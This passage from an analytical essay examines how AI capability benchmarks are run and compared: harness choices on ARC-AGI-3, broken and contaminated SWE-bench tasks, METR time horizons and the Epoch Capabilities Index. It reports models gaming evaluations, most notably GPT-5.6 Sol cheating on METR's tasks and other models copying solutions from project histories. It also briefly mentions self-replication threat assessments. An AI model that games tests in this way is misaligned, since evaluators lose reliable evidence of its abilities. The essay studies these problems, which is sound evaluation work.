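| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

Changing the harness raised Astra's best score by 37 points and made the test cheaper. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning switched off than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

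### A common harness or the lab's own

OpenAI had argued for using its own settings before it released Astra. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders explain why GPT-5.6 Sol had scored so badly. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest messages. With two settings enabled, retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. Bigio and Sanders add that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, already use both settings.

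This is a strong argument for using a lab's own harness in risk assessment. Anyone who uses Astra through OpenAI's products gets these features, and a lab that tested it only on the Standard harness would have badly underestimated it. The same loss of reasoning had impaired Anthropic's SHADE-Arena results for OpenAI's models.

A common harness is better for comparing labs. If every lab builds its own, a higher score may reflect better engineering around the model, or a harness tuned to one benchmark. OpenAI says its two settings do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3, but readers can't easily check such statements for every lab and test. ARC Prize also believes that a future system with human-level general intelligence should be able to solve the games through a minimal interface. That standard is reasonable for a test of general intelligence, but less relevant to a test of whether a model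 could help an attacker, who would use the best harness available.

ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels the conditions for each, which seems the best solution. The Standard score lets outsiders compare models and follow a trend, while the Provider Adapter score is a better estimate of what a model can do in practice. The gap between them indicates how much the model depends on software that manages its memory. The main drawback is paying for a second set of runs, which for Astra cost about $17,000 to $50,000 at each level of reasoning effort.

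Reporting scores from both harnesses doesn't stop people from mixing them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* puts Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for Sol and mentions Astra's harness in a footnote. TNW reports that the comparison spread widely, including in its own coverage. But Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. Comparing the two models on that harness gives an improvement of 55 points instead of 92, which is still very large.

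Outside testers can also check their setup against a lab's. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, used OpenAI's own coding harness to reproduce OpenAI's reported results for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Pro, a newer coding benchmark. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* also documents the hardware, because infrastructure can affect coding scores. Some people want outside organisations to run all the benchmarks that labs report.

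### Tests that reject correct answers

Even if every lab had run SWE-bench Verified in exactly the same way, its scores would have been misleading, because many of its tasks were still faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any fault they found. The audit concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults in their tests or descriptions:

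- In 35.5%, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the task description, so a model could fix the problem and still fail.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description had not asked for. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the model was told about only one.
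- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited tasks that models often failed, and faulty tasks are more common among those, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it means that about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16%, were faulty. Epoch AI had previously estimated an error rate of 5–10%. A model that solved every task except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, and this ceiling may explain part of the slowdown.

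### Contamination

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a new setting called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly specify. The model's reasoning drew on the software's release notes, which recorded that a later version had introduced this setting. Its training data had included information about the real fix, so it could write what the tests required.

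OpenAI then tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the correct solution, and had it try for up to 15 turns to get the target model to reproduce what it had memorised. Another model judged how much new information each response contained. For the strongest cases, OpenAI also checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away.

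All three models reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the new code when given only a task's identifier. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorised, so outsiders cannot subtract the effect from the scores.

Contamination is especially damaging when the tests are faulty, because memorising the original solution may be the only practical way to pass. Suppose two equally skilled models each solve 376 of the 418 sound tasks, out of 500 in total. If one has also memorised enough to pass 31 of the faulty ones, it scores 81.4% and the other scores 75.2%, so a lab that removed the benchmark from its training data would appear to have the worse model.

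Sharing a benchmark publicly makes contamination likely because labs train models on large amounts of public text and code. SWE-bench was exposed from the start because its solutions were on GitHub before the benchmark existed. After its release, people copied and discussed the tasks, which created more pages that could end up in training data. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models were likely to be contaminated.

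Authors can put a benchmark behind a password or include a canary string, an unusual sequence of characters that labs can search for when they filter training data. A canary string works only if people keep it when they copy the tasks and labs filter for it. ARC Prize goes further and reports record scores only on unpublished task sets, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Keeping tasks private, though, stops outside researchers from finding faults of this kind. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because it could read the tasks, tests and solutions. With a private benchmark, researchers have to trust the developers to look for faults.

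A model can also find the answer during the test. Each project's version history contains the human solution, so Epoch AI deletes the history after the date of the issue and blocks internet access. A lab that skipped either precaution could report a higher score under the same benchmark name.

### SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) had presented the benchmark as harder, with code that models had not seen. OpenAI found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro too, but it was rarer and less severe, and no model reproduced a complete solution.

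The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited these tasks as well and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgement, classifying 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) as broken. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and classified 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and stopped recommending it.

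Some of the faults made tasks too easy. The agents found that an incomplete solution could pass the tests for 4.1% of tasks, and the engineers put this figure at 9.4%. The remaining faults, which could make a model fail unfairly, affect nearly a quarter of tasks. A score of 80.3% therefore suggests that models passed some of these tasks by guessing, remembering or copying. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

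The two audits support one argument for external evaluations, which is that more people can examine them, while faults in an in-house test may go unnoticed for longer. OpenAI had not written SWE-bench Pro, but it could still find the faults and warn everyone who used it. However, the warning about SWE-bench Verified came 18 months after the benchmark's release, and labs had been using the scores throughout. The faults also made the scores harder to use for risk assessment. Overly strict tests made models look less capable than they were, contamination made them look more capable, and nobody knew the size of either effect for a given model.

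By September 2026, neither benchmark appeared in OpenAI's published results for Astra. The newer tests that did appear had similar differences in method, which OpenAI described in footnotes. The Claude scores on BenchCAD reflected three changes Anthropic had made to the test. For OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI used scores from the official settings because Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading in its own report. On FrontierCode, a coding test, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions similar to those in Codex.

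## METR's time horizon: forecasting from one set of tasks

METR runs the same tasks itself on models from many labs, which avoids many of the differences that made SWE-bench scores hard to compare. Like AISI, it reports each result as a time horizon, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. It also plots these horizons against the models' release dates, and the trend line allows a fairly direct test of the claim that shared evaluations help outsiders predict later models' scores.

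Benchmarks saturate too quickly for any one of them to show a long trend. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that no one had built a test easy enough to measure the abilities of GPT-2 (2019) and hard enough to challenge Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025). METR solved this by combining several sets of tasks and placing every task on one scale, the time a person needs to complete it.

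### How METR calculates a time horizon

Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and others at METR introduced the measure with three sets of tasks: 66 tasks that take a person seconds, longer software tasks called HCAST, and RE-Bench, whose AI research tasks can take an expert eight hours. METR enlarged the suite in January 2026 and called the new version Time Horizon 1.1. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can check the result. In one of the longest, the model writes code that processes payments and catches duplicates from different time zones and in different currencies. Human experts took an average of 23 hours 37 minutes on it.

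METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates a time horizon from a set of tasks. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the model. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if two people succeed, one in one hour and the other in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

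METR then tries out a new model on a small, separate set of tasks and chooses a harness that suits the model. After that, it runs the model six times on each task in the main suite. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. The process usually takes at least one or two weeks.

The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write it is

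p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length, h is the 50% time horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For p to be 80%, (t/h)^k must equal 1/4. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 4 hours and k is 1. Its 80% horizon is then 1 hour, and it should complete about 20% of 16-hour tasks. If k were 2, the 80% horizon would be 2 hours.

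In a January 2026 post on the measure's limitations, one of its creators at METR (2026) stressed that a time horizon, which people often misread, measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long a model can work independently. Models are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks as long as its horizon, so it isn't 50% on each. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Task length therefore helps predict a model's average success, but it is a poor guide to whether the model will succeed on a particular task.

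### How fast the horizon doubles

To get a trend, METR plots the logarithm of leading models' horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The answer depends heavily on which years the line covers. These are the figures that METR (2026) gave in January:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
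|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The long period has more data but gives equal weight to progress in 2020, when models worked quite differently. The short period may describe current progress better, but it includes few models, so one unusually good or bad result can easily distort the trend. A year ahead, the fastest trend gives a horizon nearly five times as long as the slowest.

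The trend line also depends on which models METR covers. METR doesn't test every leading model, and by August 2026 it still hadn't published a time horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5.

### A forecast from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6

The forecast horizon is the starting horizon multiplied by 2^(n/d), where n is the number of days ahead and d is the doubling time in days. GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025 and had a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January table. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out 182 days later. With a doubling time of 131 days, the forecast for that date is 214 × 2^(182/131), or about 561 minutes (9.3 hours).

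The first column of forecasts below starts from GPT-5. The other two show how much the answer depends on the starting point.

| Doubling time | From GPT-5 (214 minutes) | From GPT-5, if its horizon were 20% lower | From Claude Opus 4.5 (320 minutes, 73 days before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 6.8 hours | 5.4 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 131 days | 9.3 hours | 7.5 hours | 7.8 hours |
| 89 days | 14.7 hours | 11.8 hours | 9.4 hours |

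*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Extrapolated from GPT-5, the two faster trends gave forecasts on either side of that figure, and the slowest gave one more than 40% too low. This supports shared evaluations, because a forecast that started from one lab's model was about right for another's, and nobody could have made it from either lab's in-house scores.

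The success is less impressive on closer inspection. In March 2026, between the measurement of GPT-5 used here and the 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme estimates. METR (2026) says the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. The second column of forecasts applies the full 20% reduction to GPT-5, which is probably too much, and ignores any change in the doubling times. With that adjustment, the forecast from the fastest trend looks almost perfect.

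Starting a forecast from a single model is also crude, since that model may be above or below the trend, or METR may have measured it inaccurately. Starting from Opus 4.5 instead of GPT-5 lowers the fastest forecast from 14.7 hours to 9.4. It would be better to fit the trend line to all the models and read off its value at the later date.

More seriously, no one could have made these forecasts in August 2025. METR published the 89-day and 131-day figures a week before Opus 4.6 came out, and they drew on models released after GPT-5. GPT-5's published horizon in August 2025 was 2 hours 17 minutes, measured on METR's older, smaller suite. An observer using that horizon and METR's seven-month doubling time would have predicted a little over 4 hours, about a third of the eventual measurement. Part of that error comes from the change of suite, which alone raised GPT-5's horizon by more than half.

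Finally, the measurement of Opus 4.6 is too imprecise to show which trend was right. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, which includes every forecast in the table. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, the doubling time would be about a year if the true horizon were 5 hours, and 43 days if it were 66 hours.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

The original paper is a cleaner test because its trend was public before the results were known. Ziegler and colleagues reported that horizons had been doubling about every seven months, which implies 2.4-fold growth in nine months. In its January post, METR estimated that horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after publication, doubling about every three and a half months.

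However, the paper had warned that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) put the possible faster rate at one doubling every four months, which implies 4.8-fold growth over nine months. Forecasts based on that rate would have been much more accurate than those based on the headline figure. AISI's forecasts for cyberattack tasks were also too low.

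People who knew the METR data well also underestimated progress. The blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, the author considered the software engineering predictions much too conservative.

Other forecasts overestimated progress. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, included a chart of task lengths on a scale like METR's. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the chart showed models completing, by late 2026, tasks that take people months. METR's latest measurements are closer to a week. The scenario was deliberately fast and the group has since revised its forecasts, so the gap counts against the scenario more than against the method. But it shows what can go wrong when forecasters assume that a trend will keep accelerating.

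A forecast used for a safety decision may only need to show whether the next model is likely to be much more dangerous than the last. After testing GPT-5, METR concluded that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves and surviving outside human control. In November 2025 it tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found a time horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR called this an on-trend improvement and judged the model low-risk for those threats. Such a wide range makes it hard to estimate a doubling time, but even its upper end was under six hours.

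### Errors in the human times

METR's chart depends on how long people took to complete its tasks. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its averages, and many tasks have only a few successful attempts. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one resulting error, in which METR's data listed the easy version of the contributor's task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

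ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimated how much such errors matter:

- Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%.
- A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.
- The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

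The doubling time is so stable because many errors affect all the models alike. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would double too, and the line on a logarithmic plot would move up without becoming steeper. Errors that differ between short and long tasks are more serious because they can change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not test for one possible source of such errors, which is whether METR had given its hardest tasks to stronger professionals.

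The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty for a model rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly rose across tasks that take humans between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

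The dates suggest that this flat stretch did not create the apparent acceleration. By Lee's rounded figures, horizons grew from 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, doubling about every six months. Most of that growth was in the flat stretch, where doublings are easier. Horizons then grew from 40 minutes to 12 hours in 14 months, doubling every three and a half months, even though each doubling is harder on that part of the scale. If Fithian is right, METR's chart may understate how much progress has accelerated.

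In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, praises the care that went into METR's tasks but rejects altogether the premise that the time a task takes humans measures its difficulty. Fithian's results support him for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, where time is only weakly related to difficulty for a model. Outside that range, the relationship was close to what METR had assumed.

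### Too few long tasks

METR's suite reached the same limit as AISI's. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few tasks for estimating the task length at which its success rate would fall below half. METR's David Rein warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

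This is a less obvious form of saturation than a score near 100% on Cybench. A model's time horizon on METR's chart can keep rising, but the estimate depends more and more on the assumed shape of the curve and on a few long tasks.

METR's next time horizon measurement, of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, was useless because the model cheated. Before the release, OpenAI gave METR access to the final model, a helpful-only version and the model's unedited reasoning. In its June report, METR (2026) says it detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested on the same simple harness. METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model broke the rules or exploited a loophole, but it also tried two other ways of scoring these runs.

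| How METR scored the cheating runs | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures | about 11.3 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours) |
| As successes | over 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the lowest figure to the result for Opus 4.6 and the highest to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. As R&D World explains, leaving the runs out removed the data for several long tasks. The resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

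The scoring rule alone changes the horizon by a factor of 24, or about 4.6 doublings. Even with a doubling time of 89 days, that is more than a year of progress. A forecaster extending the line past June 2026 would first have had to decide how to score cheating, and that decision would have affected the forecast more than the choice of trend.

The first and last rows are best seen as rough lower and upper limits. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the run as a failure may underestimate the model's ability. Counting it as a success assumes that the model could have done every such task honestly. A lab can't use the lower limit to rule out a dangerous capability, and the upper limit was far beyond what METR could measure. The cheating itself was useful evidence about Sol's behaviour, but the horizon chart doesn't show it.

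OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report because METR had received sensitive information. They let METR publish an unflattering finding, but outsiders can't tell whether they cut other material.

### METR's new tasks

On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger set of measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

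These figures provide a second check on the trends METR published in January. OpenAI began releasing Astra 210 days after the release of Opus 4.6. From a starting point of 12 hours, doubling every 196 days gives 25 hours, every 131 days gives 36 hours and every 89 days gives 62 hours. If the working week reported for Astra means 40 hours, the 131-day trend was very close. Unlike the first forecast, this one uses doubling times that were public long before the outcome. The agreement is still only rough evidence, because the 12-hour starting point was so uncertain, METR changed the task suite in between, and the Astra figure is rounded and second-hand.

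Paying several professionals to complete tasks that take weeks would be slow and expensive, so estimates have to replace some of the timed attempts on longer tasks. The errors in human times that ErnestScribbler studied could therefore become larger at the top of the scale, where the newest models are.

Models did worse on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects this with training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. This method works best when a program can check the result, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to a choice of research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. METR's main trend line could therefore keep rising while models' judgement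 improves more slowly.

### Whether the tasks represent real work

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's chart is almost useless as a forecast of when AI will replace workers, which many people take it to be. He says the tasks are contrived and the sample of people METR timed was too small and biased. He draws partly on METR's own paper, which lists ways the tasks differ from real work: all are scored automatically, none involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have heavy penalties for mistakes.

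METR largely accepts the first criticism. It says that an 8-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, and that models do worse on messier tasks. The models' success rate also drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or freelance contractor, who knows less about a project than someone already familiar with it. It still stands by its main result, that horizons have grown exponentially, and it found similar trends in other fields, such as self-driving and computer use, though at very different levels. If the bias is similar for short and long tasks, Witkin's criticism of the sample matters less for the trend in horizons than for their level.

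Since September 2026, labs' own records have made it possible to compare METR's results with real work. OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human intervention. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports these rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
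| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

One can convert these rates roughly into time horizons by placing each group of tasks at its logarithmic midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing METR's curve through the two points. The 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon barely grows, from about 13 minutes to 16. These figures are only indicative, because each curve is based on just two points and the 80% horizons are far outside the measured range.

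On this estimate, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's agents on real research tasks was about one-eighteenth of the working week reported for METR's suite. At 80% success, Naam similarly puts the horizon at about 9 minutes on Google's internal tasks and 16 minutes on OpenAI's, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's chart gave horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the gap is widening.

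Much of the gap follows from how METR defines the time horizon. Naam notes that specialists may be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmers whose times METR uses, and a lab's researchers are specialists in their own work. That would leave a factor of three or four to be explained by messier tasks and errors in the extrapolation. But a constant difference in human speed can't explain a widening gap. The slow growth at 80% success suggests that models can now do longer tasks some of the time but haven't become much more dependable on short ones. METR had expected horizons at different success rates to follow similar trends, as its own 50% and 80% horizons have.

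Tests at other workplaces also suggest that METR's trend overstates how much work a model can take over. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the institute expects of an employee.

A company that wants to hand research over to AI needs dependable results, so the slow growth of METR's 80% success horizon is a reason to expect automation later. For an attacker who can try many times, the 50% horizon is more relevant, though even it may understate the risk.

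## The Epoch Capabilities Index: putting different benchmarks on one scale

METR runs the same tasks on every lab's models, which is slow and leaves some leading models off its chart. Most published scores come from many different tests, each run on a different selection of models. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* notes that these tests also tend to saturate within one to three years.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses linking to combine these scores into one number per model. It currently draws on 41 benchmarks. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Google DeepMind funded the paper, and two of its researchers co-wrote it. Epoch AI publishes the index's code and says the index itself is independent.

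### The model behind the index

Ho and colleagues assume that each AI model has a single capability, C, and each benchmark a single difficulty, D. The model's expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a is the benchmark's slope, which sets how steeply scores rise with capability. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a steep slope, because a model that can do one of them can do most of them. A benchmark with a wide mix of tasks has a shallow slope and can distinguish between models over a wider range of ability.

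METR's curve has the same shape, with the logarithm of the time horizon as C and the logarithm of the task's length as D. But METR has to pay people to find out how long its tasks take, while Ho and colleagues infer difficulty entirely from AI models' scores. Their approach resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who answered different questions.

One can also calculate the gap between capability and difficulty from a score s, using a(C − D) = ln(s / (1 − s)). With a slope of 1, a model that scores 70% is 0.85 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 40% is 0.41 units below it.

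### Two labs with no test in common

Suppose lab A tests its model only on test X, lab B tests its model only on test Y, and both models score 70%. If both tests have a slope of 1, each model's capability is 0.85 units above the difficulty of its own test. The model that took the harder test is therefore stronger, but nobody knows which test is harder. So the two scores don't show which model is stronger, even if both labs ran their tests perfectly.

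Suppose a third model is then run on both tests and scores 40% on X and 60% on Y. Its capability is 0.405 units below the difficulty of X and 0.405 above that of Y, so X is harder than Y by 0.81 units. A's model and B's model each exceed the difficulty of their own test by the same amount, so A's model is more capable by 0.81 units. The formula also predicts the two missing scores, those of A's model on Y and B's model on X.

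| | Test X | Test Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A's model | 70% | 84% (predicted) |
| Lab B's model | 51% (predicted) | 70% |
| Third model | 40% | 60% |

The third model could come from any lab. A test that both labs ran would also link their results. If two labs' test suites don't overlap and no model has taken tests from both, no statistical method can compare their models without some outside judgement of how hard the tests are.

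However, a comparison that relies on one shared model is imprecise. If each test had 100 questions and the chance errors in the four scores were independent, the margin of error on A's lead would be about 0.83 units, slightly larger than the lead.

The example also assumed that both slopes were known. If X has a slope of 1 but Y's slope is unknown, either model could be ahead given the same four scores. A's model leads by 1.03 units if Y's slope is 2, but B's model leads by 0.51 if it is 0.25. The result changes because B's model beat the third model by 10 points on Y, and a 10-point gap represents a larger difference in capability when the slope is shallower.

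Three capabilities, two difficulties and two slopes make seven unknowns. We can set two of them by convention, because the scale needs a zero point and a unit, as a temperature scale does. That leaves five unknowns but only four scores. A fourth model that takes both tests would add just enough overlap for a solution, because it brings one unknown and two scores, making six of each. If that model scored 60% on X and 77% on Y, the two slopes would be equal. If it scored 60% on X and 88% on Y, Y's slope would be twice X's.

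The two shared models must also differ in capability, or their scores can't be used to estimate the slopes. With exactly as many scores as unknowns, a chance error in any score carries through to the estimates. A dependable link needs several shared models that span a range of ability and whose scores are not all close to 0% or 100%. Near those extremes, a small error in a score causes a large error in estimated capability, because going from 98% to 99% implies about as large a gain in capability as going from 50% to 67%.

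### Fitting the real scores

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 there would have been if every model had been tested on every benchmark. They kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks, to increase the overlap.

A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them all together to minimise the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty that discourages extreme values. This takes a few seconds. To fix the zero point and unit of the scale, the researchers set the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its slope to 1.

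Epoch AI then stretches and shifts the scale for its public index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI says a single score means nothing by itself, but differences between scores can be compared, so a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. The program fits all the data together, so a model's score can change slightly when Epoch AI adds results for other models.

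The scores used in the index vary in quality. Epoch AI runs several of the benchmarks itself in a consistent way. Other scores come from independent leaderboards or from developers, whose methods differ, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, and developers can choose to publish only their best results. To look for signs of such selection, Ho and colleagues estimated models' capabilities twice, once from benchmarks on which at least one leading lab had reported a score and once from benchmarks on which none had. The estimates were 0.12 units higher on the first set, equivalent to two or three months of progress, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

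### From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

The table gives some values of the public index. They come from different editions, so small differences between them are not meaningful.

| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 130 (by definition) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 (by definition) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

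The best OpenAI models gained about 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and about 16 a year between GPT-5 and Astra. These gains are large compared with the uncertainty in a single model's score. For Gemini 3 Pro, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4, a range equal to about half a year's progress. The index can therefore measure progress over two years, but it often can't rank models released within a few months of each other.

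Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. Epoch AI connects the change with reasoning models and labs' growing use of reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues also found a break in April 2024, but they point out that it came several months before reasoning models, so the dates fit only roughly.

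They also tested how reliably their method detects such changes, using simulated data in which they knew the true pace. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months if it affected all models. But when the pace had not changed, the method gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the conditions. If the pace doubles in one period out of five and the method never misses it, an alarm raises the probability of a real acceleration from 20% to only about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further. Their rule requires at least a twofold increase, so the 2024 change, which they measured at 1.95 times, would narrowly have failed to count.

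### Predicting scores and time horizons

The index gives outsiders two kinds of forecast. The first fills gaps in the grid, like the predicted scores in the example above. Ho and colleagues tested this by hiding a tenth of the scores at a time and predicting them from the rest. The mean squared error was 0.0098, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The predictions are therefore useful for judging whether a model would score nearer 30% or 70% on a test its developer skipped, but the error is far too large to settle the differences of two or three points that labs advertise.

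This test covered only models and benchmarks that also had other scores in the data. A new benchmark's difficulty and slope are unknown, so the index can't predict scores on it until several models have taken it. Even then, early estimates can be wrong. For example, Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all models so far have scored close to zero on them.

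The second kind of forecast is about future models and requires extending the trend in capability. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues put this trend at 0.55 units a year, with a range of 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-6 Astra came out nearly 13 months after GPT-5, so the trend implied a gain of 0.59 units. On the public scale that is 14 to 17 points, depending on which of two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet the 130 refers to. The forecast for Astra would have been 164 to 167, and its actual value was 167. Anyone could have made this forecast nine months ahead from published data. It worked partly because the pace stayed steady. A forecast made the same way in September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, would have slightly underestimated progress.

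The method also predicts METR's time horizons quite well, even though METR's task suite is not among the paper's 38 benchmarks. Ho and colleagues worked out a conversion from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon using about 60% of the models METR had measured, then checked it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variation between models, more than most single benchmarks did. GPQA Diamond alone explained 75%, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%.

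For GPT-5, the conversion gives a time horizon of about 3 hours, between METR's original figure of 2.3 hours and its revised figure of 3.6. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to 0.19 units, or roughly 5 points on the public scale.

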